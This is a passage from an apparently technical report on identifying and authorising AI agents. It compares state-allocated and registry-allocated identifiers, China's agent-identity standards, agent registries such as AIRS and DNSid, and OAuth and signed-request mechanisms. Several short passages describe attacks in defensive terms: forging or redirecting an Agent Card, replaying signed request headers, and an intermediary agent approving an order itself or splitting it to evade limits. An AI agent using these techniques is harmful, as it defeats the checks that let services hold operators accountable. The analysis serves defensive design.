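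Digital signatures would stop agents from copying one another's identifiers, but a fake registry can still issue credentials with mathematically valid signatures. The hotel's software would therefore need a reliable list of which issuers act for which states, and somebody would have to keep impostors off it.

Individual states can reduce the abuse of their own flags. Landlocked Malawi discovered a fake Malawi Ship Registry and reported it to Interpol, and the number of ships falsely flying its flag fell from 27 in September 2025 to eight, according to the Shipping Tribune. But some ships move to other flags. Windward found that tankers switched to other fraudulent registries or to genuine flags with weak enforcement, and that about 60 moved to Russia's flag in the first half of 2026. In January, the tanker *Bella 1* tried to become the Russian-flagged *Marinera* while the US Coast Guard was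 pursuing it. An AI agent's operator could switch registries even faster, because an agent has no physical markings to change.

### China's national standards

No international body allocates blocks of agent identifiers to states, but China has started to issue identifiers under its own standards. On 26 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China announced a seven-part series on agent interconnection, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. It introduces a Chinese protocol family called Agent Interconnection Protocols, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a bulletin on Chinese standards for European readers. The seven parts cover:

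- the general architecture (Part 1);
- identity codes, including how to encode, assign and manage them (Part 2);
- identity management, meaning registration, accounts, credentials and authentication (Part 3);
- descriptions of what an agent can do (Part 4);
- how agents find one another (Part 5);
- how they interact, in pairs or groups (Part 6);
- how they use outside tools (Part 7).

Getting a code resembles applying for a radio licence. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), an identity registration service provider verifies the agent, creates an account, allocates an identity code and issues credentials. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke them. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact, so a hotel's agent would learn the code of the agent placing an order. A2A, by contrast,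 requires a card only from the agent that takes on the work.

The ministry describes the codes as part of a hierarchical identifier system but does not list their fields. In such a system, the first part of an identifier typically indicates an issuer or a group, and later parts narrow it down to a single item, as in the call sign W1AW. Each code belongs to exactly one agent, but it is unclear from the ministry's explanation whether two running copies count as one agent or two. Verification, account creation and revocation would be cumbersome for an instance that lasts a minute, so the system seems better suited to products or deployments.

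The codes are not yet mandatory, because "GB/Z" marks a guiding technical document that companies may choose to follow. SESEC reports that the Standardization Administration plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot organisations test them, which could require every agent operating in China to have a compatible identifier. 国家标准委 (2026), a notice the Administration issued on 27 June, sets an 18-month timetable for a separate mandatory standard on basic security requirements for agent applications.

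Uptake has started but is small. Companies and universities including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom joined the first pilots of the protocols in December 2025, according to 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. At a ceremony in Beijing in July 2026, the organisers issued the first batch of more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries, according to 卢's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a state television report. China had 4.95 million active agents in 2026, according to *今年活跃智能体已达495万个！我国工业互联网体系化发展领跑全球* (2026) by 央视财经, the broadcaster's finance channel. The first batch was therefore roughly one code for every 2,500 active agents, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of an agent.

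The same channel cites a forecast that the number of active agents in China will grow by more than 150% a year until 2030. Four years at that rate would multiply the number by 39 (2.5^4), to over 190 million, which is more than 11 times the number of addresses in the worldwide aircraft system.

China may also end up with more than one system. In October 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, opened a trial network for agent identifiers and identity, according to the *Securities Times* (证券时报) report *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. Its services include identifier registration, identity checks and agent address lookup. If the two sets of identifiers do not work together, a relying party will have to support both or turn some agents away.

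A Chinese identity code would currently be of limited use to the hotel in Japan. The hotel's software would have to recognise the issuer, and the hotel would have to trust the issuer's checks. No international body prevents another country from issuing the same string. China has published an English version of the standards and plans to promote them abroad, so other countries could adopt the format. Those countries would still need to agree with China on who may issue which codes.

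### How far the comparison holds

| | Radio station on land | Ship or aircraft | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Usually fixed, and its signal helps to locate it | Moves, but is in one place at a time | May have copies in several countries |
| Hardware | A transmitter | A hull or airframe, with a transmitter | Often rented computers, which it can leave |
| Permission | Usually a licence before it transmits | Registration before it sails or flies internationally | Usually none |
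| Copying | Requires another transmitter | Requires another ship or aircraft | Takes seconds |

The radio rules already cover stations that move, which makes an agent's lack of a fixed location less of an obstacle. Under Article 19, a mobile station belongs to the territory of the state responsible for it, wherever it is, so a Japanese ship keeps its Japanese number off the coast of Brazil. Similarly, an agent could carry the prefix of the state responsible for its operator, even if it ran on rented computers in Ireland.

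Agents' lack of dedicated hardware is a bigger difficulty. If two ships transmit the same number from different oceans, at least one of them is using the wrong number, but two copies of an agent can run in different countries under one identifier and both be using it correctly, unless the rules require a new identifier for each copy. Inspectors can also board a ship or seize a transmitter. AI systems with a body are easier to label than agents, which have no equivalent object to carry the label. *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), from the Beijing Municipal Government, describes a platform that can give each humanoid robot a unique identity for its whole life, from development to recycling.

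States license radio stations partly to prevent interference, and an unlicensed transmitter risks revealing its location whenever it transmits. But anyone with a suitable computer can download a model and run an agent without asking the state. Some operators would not know that they needed an identifier, as in Anthropic's test incidents. A state scheme would mainly cover operators that chose to apply, unless services refused agents without identifiers.

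The most useful feature to keep is that a state is responsible for each block of identifiers. If the order for 40 rooms carried a Singaporean prefix, the hotel would know which authority to contact even if it had never heard of the operator. The authority could pass on a complaint or suspend the operator's identifier.

This works only if the state answers. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships with foreign owners, and the IMO has focused on getting such states to take proper control of their ships. Agent operators might also look for a lenient state. Assigning each operator to the country where it is established would make this harder, although a company could still set up a subsidiary abroad. European ports inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor safety record. Services could likewise ask for a deposit from agents whose state ignores complaints, but honest operators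 from that state would have to pay it too.

State allocation also gives governments power over who may use agents. A government could refuse an identifier to a critic or revoke one as punishment. If hotels, banks and websites around the world accepted only agents with state-issued identifiers, that decision would also limit the person's access to services in other countries. People in a country that issued no identifiers would have the same problem, unless they could get one from another issuer.

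## Identifiers allocated by registries, as with internet numbers

The internet's numbering system covers almost every country without allocating numbers to governments. Private non-profit organisations distribute the numbers under contracts, and anyone who runs a network can apply. A similar system for agents would make it harder for a government to deny its critics an identifier.

### How an address reaches a user

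An IP address is a number that networks use to deliver data to a device. In the older version, IPv4, an address has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Addresses on the public internet have to be unique, because if two networks announce the same address, some of the data meant for one will go to the other.

A block of addresses reaches a user in four steps:

1. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the central pool and allocates large blocks to five regional registries. One of them is AFRINIC, which serves Africa and the Indian Ocean. It once received the 1,048,576 addresses from 45.96.0.0 to 45.111.255.255, according to AFRINIC's *Latest News & Announcements (2026)*.
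2. The regional registry allocates a smaller block to a network and lists the holder in a public database. An internet provider in Kenya might receive the 1,024 addresses from 45.96.0.0 to 45.96.3.255.
3. The provider announces to neighbouring networks that it can deliver data to those addresses, and they pass the announcement on.
4. The provider assigns an address to a customer, sometimes only for a day, and may share it among many customers.

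Networks also need autonomous system numbers, which identify them when they exchange routes. Allocation again starts with IANA, which in 2026 gave AFRINIC a block of 1,024 numbers, from AS329728 to AS330751.

Each organisation in this chain only needs to know whom it gave addresses to. An investigator can look up an address in the regional registry's database and find the provider, but only the provider's own records show which customer had the address at the time. If an agent runs on rented computers, the database identifies the cloud company that owns them. An agent registry with one entry per operator would divide the records in the same way.

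### How domain names differ

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit based in California, is responsible for IANA and also coordinates domain names such as example.com. It has a contract with one registry operator for each general ending, such as Verisign for .com. Competing companies called registrars rent the names to the public, and a customer, called the registrant, loses the name if they don't pay the fee. National organisations run country endings such as .jp.

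A computer finds example.com through the domain name system (DNS). It queries a root server to find the servers for .com, one of those to find the servers for example.com, and one of those to get the site's IP address. If the registry operator removes the domain, the site becomes unreachable by name once other computers' temporary copies of the responses expire.

Removing an IP address from a registry's database has much less effect, because networks deliver data according to one another's announcements, although many now check the registries' signed certificates first. In 2026 AFRINIC reported that someone was using part of its reserved address space without authorisation. Removing an agent from a register would similarly do nothing unless hotels, banks and websites checked the register before dealing with it.

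### Contracts instead of a treaty

Internet numbers are governed mainly by contracts and policies, unlike radio call signs, which states agree on in a treaty. ICANN (2025) describes its role as coordinating the allocation of IP and autonomous system numbers at the topmost level. The regional registries are membership organisations whose members, mostly networks, discuss and agree on the allocation policies. A network that receives addresses signs an agreement to follow those policies.

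ICANN used to perform the IANA functions under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which also had to authorise changes to the DNS root. Many other governments objected to one state having this role. The contract expired on 1 October 2016 without a replacement, and an ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers now performs the functions.

A new scheme based on contracts would not need ratification by any parliament, and an operator could sign up even if its own government took no interest. But contracts bind only the parties, and disputes go to national courts. AFRINIC, the registry for Africa, is a company registered in Mauritius, so a Mauritian court can decide who runs it.

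### The shortage of IPv4 addresses

IANA allocated its last large blocks of IPv4 addresses in February 2011. In 2015 the North American registry became the fourth of the five regional registries to run out of freely available addresses, leaving only AFRINIC able to allocate them freely, according to AFRINIC's announcement at the time. IPv6, a newer version of the Internet Protocol, has 2^128 addresses, but many networks still need IPv4 to reach the parts of the internet that have not switched.

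The shortage turned addresses into valuable assets. Companies that need more now buy or lease them from current holders. At $20 each, a million addresses would be worth $20 million, so holders are likely to resist if a registry tries to take some back.

### The AFRINIC crisis

AFRINIC has been in dispute with Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company, since 2021, when it moved to reclaim the company's IPv4 addresses. Cloud Innovation obtained a court order to stop it. According to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, the company had received 6,291,456 addresses from AFRINIC in four blocks, the first in July 2013 and the others over the next three years. ISPA (2025), the South African internet providers' association, traces all the litigation between the two to these addresses.

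The dispute is partly about where the addresses are used. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* reports measurements that link Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses found outside the continent. The measurements suggest where the addresses are used, but they do not establish whether the company broke its contract.

The litigation then spread to control of the registry. In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver to preserve AFRINIC's assets and organise elections for a new board, according to CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa's Internet Resources?*. AFRINIC held an election in June 2025, but the receiver annulled it over suspected irregularities in the powers of attorney that some voters used. By August AFRINIC had gone nearly three years without a functioning board. A second election in September produced one.

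ICANN challenged the arrangements for the June election, but the court ruled that it had no standing (Internet Governance Project, *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil?*, 2025). In July 2025 Cloud Innovation petitioned the court to wind AFRINIC up and appoint a liquidator of the company's choice (AFRINIC, *Communiqué*, 2025). Cloud Innovation argued that only liquidation could protect the networks that depend on the registry. The court allowed ICANN to join this case in May 2026 (AFRINIC, 2026).

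The receiver was still in place in December 2026. The board needed the receiver's consent to set up an AFRINIC management committee and to choose a chief executive, Mike Silber, who takes office in January 2027. CircleID reported that an unnamed judge expected the petition back in court in February, though no published order sets that date. The two sides also disagree about whether Cloud Innovation is a member. *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company relies on an October extract from the companies register and a 2025 court order. AFRINIC has demanded that the register entry be removed.

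AFRINIC has kept operating throughout, as its new block of network numbers shows, and networks can keep using addresses they already have while a registry is in trouble. An outage at an agent registry might be more disruptive. If hotels checked an agent's status before every booking, it could stop legitimate agents from working within minutes.

The crisis also shows how hard it can be to replace a failing registry. The original criteria for regional registries, from 2001, dealt with establishing new ones. The registries' representatives completed a third version of a replacement document in 2026, and its drafts also cover withdrawing recognition from a registry. The founders of an agent registry could prepare for some of these problems before they issue the first identifier. They could store copies of the records with an independent organisation, choose a successor, and give holders a quick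 appeal before anyone removes them from the registry.

### Agent registries and directories

Several projects already name or list agents. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares some of the main ones. Two of these projects originated at Cisco (AGNTCY) and MIT (NANDA), which employ some of the paper's authors, so the comparison is not entirely independent.

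The MCP Registry is a central list of MCP servers. A publisher logs in with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and uploads a description of the server. To use a name based on a domain, such as com.microsoft, the publisher must also place a code in the domain's DNS records. The registry stores only descriptions, and applications keep their own copies of the list. If the registry removed a malicious server, an application with an old copy of the list might still show it.

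A2A has no compulsory registry. An agent's owner publishes an Agent Card for it at a standard location on the owner's domain, and other agents fetch the card from there or find it through a directory. The website's certificate shows that the card came from that domain, but not that its description of the agent is true.

AGNTCY's directory has no central index. Software computes a fingerprint from each agent's record and uses it as the record's name, so changing the record changes the name. A search for a skill, such as hotel booking, returns fingerprints, and a second search finds computers that hold the matching records. The software then checks who signed them. NANDA, which began at MIT, instead has an index that leads to a file of facts about each agent, backed by signed credentials.

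*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) described a directory with names modelled on DNS, digital certificates and periodic renewal. *ANS v2* (2026), an IETF draft from April, ties every agent to an actual domain. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, then issues one certificate for the server and another for a specific version of the agent. It records each change in an append-only log, so nobody can quietly delete old entries. A relying party can check only the certificates, compare them with details in DNS as well, or, for a risky transaction, also check the log.

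*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual's draft updated in October, proposes a system (AIRS) that is closer to a new institution. AIRS copies the division of work in domain names: a governance authority sets the rules, one operator runs the registry, and competing registrars enrol agents. Each agent receives a permanent random identifier such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. The identifiers have no vowels, so they cannot spell words that speculators might want. Agents can also have readable names, and fees for these could help fund the system.

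| System | Who creates the name | Who can withdraw it | What the checks cover | How lookup works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | The publisher, within the registry's rules | The registry's operators | A GitHub account and, for some names, a domain | Applications copy a central list |
| A2A card | The domain's holder | The domain's holder, or a company that can suspend the domain | Control of the domain | Software fetches the card from the domain |
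| AGNTCY | Software, from the record's contents | Nobody, though hosts can drop the record | The record's contents and signature | Search by skill, then by fingerprint |
| NANDA | The index and the agent's owner | The index's operators | Signed statements about the agent | The index leads to a file of facts |
| ANS v2 | The domain's holder and a registration authority | Either of them | Control of the domain | DNS, certificates and, if needed, a log |
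| AIRS | One registry operator | Nobody | Control of a key and, at some levels, the hardware | A query to the registry |
| DNSid | The domain's holder | The domain's holder, or a company that can suspend the domain | Signatures by the holder and the agent | DNS, then web pages and a log |
| Name derived from a key | Software, from the key | Nobody | Control of the key | No registry needed |

Most of these directories help a customer find an agent that offers a service. The Canadian operator's agent could have used one to choose the Singaporean agent. The directories are less useful to the hotel, because the agent it wants to identify has already contacted it.

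A common way to query the records would help relying parties that deal with several registries. *An RDAP Profile for Agent Identifier Registration Data* (Yu, 2026), from the China Internet Network Information Center, proposes one. It adapts RDAP, the protocol already used to look up the holders of domains and IP addresses. The response to a query could include an agent's network location, whether the agent is still active and whether its identifier has been revoked. AIRS would also use RDAP.

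### A lookup through DNS

In July 2026, Vint Cerf, who helped to design the internet's basic protocols, became an adviser to Innovation Labs, a division of the domain company Identity Digital (Constantin, 2026). The division's project to identify AI agents uses a design called DNSid, which gives each agent a domain name and links it to the organisation or person responsible. Identity Digital has a commercial interest in this approach because it runs top-level domains, and it claims to have the world's largest portfolio of them (Identity Digital, 2026).

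Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, sets out the checks. Suppose the agent that orders 40 rooms gives its name as booking.sg-travel.example. The hotel's software would do the following:

1. It asks DNS for the text record at _dnsid.booking.sg-travel.example. If it finds more than one, it rejects the name.
2. It checks that the record is complete. The record states which domain is accountable (here, sg-travel.example) and gives the web addresses of two public keys, a status page and a log.
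3. It downloads the accountable organisation's public key and checks the organisation's signature on the record.
4. It connects to the agent at booking.sg-travel.example and checks the certificate for that name.
5. It finds the agent's first entry in the log and checks that both the organisation and the agent signed it. Without the agent's signature, an organisation could claim an agent that had never agreed to the link. If the agent has changed its key since then, the log must also connect the old key to the new one.
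6. It checks the status page. If the page is unavailable or out of date, it must not treat the agent as active.

If everything matches, the hotel knows that the holder of sg-travel.example has accepted responsibility for the agent and has not revoked it. It does not yet know the holder's legal name, because an agent can use a DNSid name without making the legal name public. Finding that name may require help from the registrar or a legal order. The hotel also does not know whether anyone authorised 40 rooms.

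The log is useful in a dispute that arises months after an order. The domain may have a new holder by then, but the log still shows who was accountable on the day of the order and which key the agent was using. The current draft has no procedure for transferring an agent to a new accountable organisation while preserving its history, or for recovering when the organisation loses its key.

Revocation depends mainly on the accountable organisation, since it controls the status page and log. If the Singaporean operator ignores the hotel's complaint, the operator's agent stays active. A registrar or registry could suspend the domain, but this might also take the operator's website, email and other agents offline.

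Drake objects to using domain names as permanent identities because a holder can lose one and somebody else can then register it. AIRS never reassigns an identifier, and no organisation in the system can revoke one. This protects an agent's user from a hostile government or company, although a court could still shut down a registrar and interrupt its credentials. It also protects an agent that has caused harm. The central record contains no contact details for an operator, so the hotel could recognise a returning agent without knowing whom to contact. DNSid is more useful when the hotel needs somebody to take responsibility for the order, as long as the domain's registration leads to a real person or organisation.

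### A lookup with a self-certifying identifier

A self-certifying identifier is derived from a public key, so anyone can check that the two match. The agent creates a key pair and uses a fingerprint of the public key as its name, without having to apply to anyone for it.

The small RSA key from the first example can show how this works. The agent publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. As a toy fingerprint, its software joins the public numbers to make 553, squares that to get 305,809, and keeps the last three digits. The agent's name is therefore 809. The hotel checks it as follows:

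1. The agent sends its name, 809, and its public numbers, 55 and 3.
2. The hotel's software repeats the calculation and gets 809, so the key belongs with the name.
3. The hotel sends a number it has just chosen at random, 7.
4. The agent raises 7 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and returns the remainder, 28.
5. The hotel raises 28 to the 3rd power, which gives 21,952, and divides by 55. The remainder is 7, so the agent has the private key.

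The hotel has done this without contacting anyone else. This toy example has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so an impostor could easily make another key whose fingerprint is 809. Real fingerprints are commonly 256 bits long, and nobody could find a second key with the same fingerprint in any practical amount of time.

The hotel can now recognise agent 809 if it returns, but the signature check, like any other, does not identify the operator. If someone steals the key, no registry can cancel the name, and the victim has to warn relying parties some other way. A blocked agent can create another key and return under a new name a moment later.

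### What an agent registry would be for

Internet numbers need a coordinator because they are limited and two networks cannot use the same address at once. Agents can have much longer names, which software can choose at random. If n agents each choose from N possible names, there are about n²/2 pairs of agents, and each pair has a 1 in N chance of matching. The chance of any match is therefore roughly n²/(2N), when that value is small.

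If a trillion agents chose random 128-bit names, the probability that at least two would share a name would be about (10^12)² ÷ (2 × 3.4 × 10^38), or 1.5 × 10^-15, which is roughly 1 in 680 trillion. Random 64-bit names would be too short, since about 27,000 pairs would match, but a coordinator that issued 64-bit numbers in order would have more than enough for every agent.

AIRS identifiers are in between. Each has 20 letters from a 19-letter alphabet, which allows about 3.76 × 10^25 combinations, so the chance that any two of a trillion random identifiers match is about 1.3%. The operator has to compare each new identifier with the existing ones, but five more letters would make a match about 2.5 million times less likely.

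The calculation assumes that the choices are random. A software fault could make many machines produce the same sequence of supposedly random numbers, and a thief can copy a name on purpose. Deriving names from keys solves the copying problem, because the thief would also need the private key.

An agent registry therefore isn't necessary just to keep names unique. It could still be worth having for one of three other reasons.

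- **Verification.** A registry can check facts that no calculation reveals, such as whether an operator is a registered company. Most of the designs above check only that an applicant controls a domain, an account or a key. An international scheme would need to add a check of the legal person behind it.
- **Discovery.** A directory can help agents find services, but this does not require a single worldwide registry. Several directories can list the same agent, just as several websites can list the same hotel.
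- **Revocation.** A registry can warn every relying party at once that an agent is dangerous or that someone has stolen its key. This is most valuable when the operator refuses to act, but somebody then has to decide who is right. AFRINIC's attempt to take back addresses shows how long that can take when the holder has money and a good lawyer.

For the hotel, the best argument for a registry is that it would verify the operator and provide a quick way to suspend an agent. Suspension could be temporary while the operator appeals, and the registry could keep the entry visible so the hotel could still find the operator later.

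### Hardware as a source of scarcity

Free identifiers are easy to abandon. To address this, a registry could charge a fee or verify each company, but AIRS offers a way to link identities to physical chips instead. Many computers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip or protected component that stores cryptographic keys. Its manufacturer certifies a key unique to that TPM. A registrar sends a challenge that only this TPM can answer, and the registry permanently records the TPM's fingerprint so that the TPM can never support a second identity. A physical security key, such as a YubiKey, can serve the same purpose.

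If a security key costs $50, an operator that wants to pose as 1,000 customers has to spend $50,000. This could discourage someone from collecting 1,000 free trials, but it would be a small expense for a criminal who expects to steal millions. Posing as many customers is also easier for a company that owns 10,000 suitable servers, because it already has 10,000 chips.

The method has other costs and leaves many agents out:

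- Agents on rented cloud computers usually have access only to a virtual TPM, which the cloud company can create in software. AIRS puts these at a lower level that makes no promise of scarcity. The secure chips in phones do not qualify for the highest levels either.
- A server that runs hundreds of agents normally supports only one identity at the highest level. Each additional one needs its own physical security key.
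- An agent whose only chip breaks loses control of its identity for good. The owner can avoid this by enrolling a spare in advance, which means buying more hardware.
- The buyer of a second-hand computer cannot use its chip for a new identity at the highest level if a previous owner enrolled it.
- The governance authority decides which manufacturers to accept. If it rejects a country's main supplier, people there may have to import security keys.

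Drake allows agents with no special hardware to enrol at the lowest level, but that level would be of little use if services refused those agents. The highest levels depend on honest registrars, since a corrupt one could invent chip fingerprints that the registry could not recognise as false.

The technology is at an early stage. The governance authority does not exist yet, and the trial registry supports only the commands for creating an agent's entry and checking for duplicates. Drake has tried the latest TPM enrolment method on four TPMs, and both services listed as accepting the identities are Drake's own.

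Even a perfect chip check would reveal very little about who placed the hotel's order, because malicious software on the same computer could use the chip and the chip does not contain its owner's name. Hardware is more promising for limiting how many accounts an anonymous user can open.

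## Proving an agent's identity and authority during an interaction

The hotel can use a registry to find out who holds an identifier, but it still has to check that the agent placing the order is that holder and was allowed to book 40 rooms. Current specifications each cover part of this. A2A's signed Agent Cards and Web Bot Auth help software recognise an agent, MCP uses OAuth for permissions, and WIMSE covers the credentials programs present to each other. None of them carries the Brazilian firm's limit of 4 rooms all the way to the hotel.

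### Agent Cards and their signatures

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets an agent's owner sign its card but does not require it. Signing and checking work as follows:

1. The owner's software removes any existing signatures and most fields that only hold default values. It puts the rest into a standard form, with the field names in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces.
2. It signs the resulting text and attaches the signature, a label for the key and, optionally, a web address for the public key.
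3. Another agent's software fetches the card, rebuilds the same text, obtains the public key and checks the signature.

Both sides must build exactly the same text. If one program keeps an empty field that the other removes, a genuine card will fail the check.

An encrypted connection protects the card on its way from the owner's website. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that the signature is useful later, because it stays with the card when somebody stores it or passes it through a directory.

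A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact contents. It shows that the signer represents the hotel only if the customer's agent already has reason to trust the public key. If the agent accepts whatever key it finds at the address in the card, a forger can sign a false card and supply a matching key. Ghumare describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address to which other agents send their work. Checking the signature against the genuine owner's key would expose the change.

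When an agent asks a hotel's agent to book 40 rooms over A2A, the hotel's agent must authenticate every request. It uses a method listed on its own Agent Card, such as OAuth or a certificate. The ordering agent obtains its credentials beforehand, outside A2A, and does not need to present a card of its own. The hotel's own software then decides whether that agent may book the rooms.

The hotel's agent can use A2A to ask for approval by pausing the task, marking it as needing authorisation and explaining that 40 rooms is an unusually large order. The Singaporean operator's agent can then pause its own task and pass the question to the Canadian operator's agent, which can pass it to the firm, where somebody would probably notice the mistake. But the Singaporean operator's agent could instead approve the order itself, because A2A does not require the firm's signature on the reply. If the reply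 includes a credential, every agent along the way might be able to read it, so the specification recommends encrypting the credential and making it usable only by the agent that asked.

### MCP and OAuth

Suppose the hotel offers its booking system as an MCP server. Authorisation is optional in MCP. Where a server uses it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out roughly these steps:

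1. The agent's application sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to information about how to get access. It should also name the permission needed, which might be "rooms:book". OAuth calls such a permission a scope.
2. The application finds the hotel's authorisation server, which issues tokens, and gives its client identifier.
3. A browser page opens, and the person who holds the account approves the access.
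4. The authorisation server returns a temporary code. The application exchanges it for an access token, and proves in doing so that it made the original request.
5. The application includes the token in every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, has not expired, was meant for this server and covers the requested action.

A valid token proves that the hotel's authorisation server granted certain permissions to some application, but not that the sender is that application, because it is a bearer token, which anyone holding it can use. It also doesn't show where the task began. The account holder in step 3 is probably the Singaporean operator, so nobody in Brazil sees the approval page.

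The hotel can add its own precaution. MCP lets a server decide which permission a request needs based on its details, so the hotel could require a separate group-booking permission for more than 10 rooms. Its server would then refuse the order for 40, and the application would have to go back to the account holder. But 10 is the hotel's threshold, not the firm's limit, so an order for 8 rooms would still go through.

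*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) reviews the six changes that the July 2026 revision of MCP made to authorisation. An application must now check which authorisation server a response came from, if the response names one, and must not reuse one server's client credentials with another. The revision also explains how applications can keep access during long tasks. These changes make it harder to trick an application into trusting the wrong server, but they do not add a way to pass on the firm's limit.

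Many MCP servers have used a simpler method, the static API key, which is a secret string that a program sends with its requests and that keeps working until somebody changes it. In an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, cited by the blog IAMDevBox, 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis covered published code, so it may not reflect the servers that large companies run privately.

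### Workload identity

*Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software that runs for a particular purpose, so an agent is one kind of workload. Systems that follow one set of security rules form a trust domain. The Singaporean operator's domain might be sg-travel.example. A service within the domain issues the booking agent a credential that contains the agent's identifier and a public key. The agent's software, or the platform that runs it, keeps the matching private key.

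When the agent contacts another service, it presents the credential and uses the private key to prove that the credential belongs to it. Someone who copies the credential but not the private key cannot use it. For older systems, WIMSE also allows ordinary bearer tokens, which lack this protection.

A successful check proves that the sender can use the private key that sg-travel.example associates with that identifier. It doesn't prove that sg-travel.example belongs to a real travel company, or that a customer asked for a booking. The identifier can name a service, a program or a single instance, depending on the domain's policy, so a hotel that doesn't know the policy can't tell whether two orders with the same identifier came from the same instance.

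The design is more complete within one organisation than between several. In the July 2026 draft, the section on crossing boundaries still contains a note to align it with related OAuth work. The same section describes gateways that replace an instance's name with a more general one before a request leaves the company. This keeps outsiders from learning how the company's systems are arranged, but it also prevents the hotel from blocking one faulty instance.

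### Signed web requests

Many agents use ordinary websites instead of MCP or A2A. An IETF working group is developing Web Bot Auth for these agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. Meunier works at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and Major at Google. A signed request carries three extra headers, which are short fields sent ahead of the content. One holds the signature. Another lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key made it. The third gives a web address that leads to the sender's public keys. The website downloads the keys to check the signature, and can recognise the agent next time by the address where it found them.

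According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and start again with another.

The signature need not cover the order itself. It must cover at least the website's name and the header that leads to the keys. A signature that covers only these is valid for any page and any content on that website until it expires, and the draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. Suppose an agent signs a request for the hotel's price list at 9 a.m. with a 24-hour expiry. Anyone who obtains the headers, perhaps from a badly protected log, could attach them to an order for 40 rooms until 9 a.m. the next day, and the signature would pass.

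To prevent this, the agent can also sign a fingerprint of the request's content. The draft does not require this, because most automated requests only fetch pages. The hotel could accept the minimum signature from an agent reading its price list, but ask for a fuller one that includes a single-use number before it takes an order.

A request can carry signatures from several parties, and one signature can cover another. The covering signature shows that the earlier one was present, but the draft rules out treating it as proof of delegation or consent. If the Singaporean operator's signature covered the Canadian operator's, the hotel would learn that both took part but not what either was permitted to do.

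### Delegation across organisations

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out what a complete system would need. Reece is a consultant, and the IETF has not adopted the draft. The draft's central rule is that each step in a delegation chain may narrow the authority it received but never widen it. The relying party must be able to verify this from the information it receives, without a special agreement for the interaction and without contacting the organisation where the chain began.

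For a limit on rooms, let m₁ be the limit in the first grant, m₂ the limit in the next, and so on up to mₖ. An order for n rooms is within the limit only if

m₁ ≥ m₂ ≥ … ≥ mₖ ≥ n.

Dates, prices and permitted hotels follow the same principle, so each grant must allow a subset of what the one before it allowed.

In the example, a chain of signed limits could work like this:

1. The Brazilian firm signs a grant that lets the holder of the Canadian operator's agent's key book up to 4 rooms at the hotel on certain dates.
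2. The Canadian operator's agent signs a second grant on the same terms for the holder of the Singaporean operator's agent's key, and attaches the first.
3. The Singaporean operator's agent signs an order for 40 rooms and sends it with both grants.
4. The hotel's software checks the firm's signature on the first grant. It uses the key named there to check the second grant, and the key named in the second to check the order. All three signatures are valid.
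5. The software compares the numbers. The second limit is no higher than the first, but 40 is more than 4, so it rejects the order. The agent can then send a corrected order for 4 rooms.

The hotel would accept the order if the Singaporean operator's agent presented an ordinary bearer token with the "rooms:book" permission. The hotel would find the token genuine, current and meant for its server, but the token would not include the limit of 4. Tying the token to a private key would stop a thief from using a copy but would not add the limit. The hotel's authorisation server could write a limit into the token, but it has never been in contact with the Brazilian firm.

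| What goes wrong | Token that permits booking | Chain of signed limits |
|---|---|---|
| The Singaporean operator's agent misreads 4 as 40 | Hotel accepts | Hotel rejects the order |
| The Canadian operator's agent issues a grant for 40 | Hotel accepts | Hotel rejects that grant, because it exceeds the firm's |
| The firm types 40 instead of 4 | Hotel accepts | Hotel accepts |
| The Singaporean operator's agent places ten orders for 4 rooms | Hotel accepts | Hotel accepts, unless it adds up the orders under the grant |

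A hotel can catch an agent that splits a large booking into ten small orders only if the firm's grant of authority sets a total limit and the hotel counts the agent's orders against it. If the grant did not name a hotel, the agent could book 4 rooms at each of ten hotels, and none of them would notice a problem. The firm could avoid this by choosing the hotel first and naming it in the grant, or by relying on a payment company that sees all ten purchases.

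The hotel also has to know whose key signed the first grant. According to Reece, software can obtain a key automatically, but establishing that it belongs to a real organisation takes an initial check that no protocol can eliminate. After that, a signed record can link the organisation's old keys to its new ones, so the hotel need not repeat the check when the keys change.

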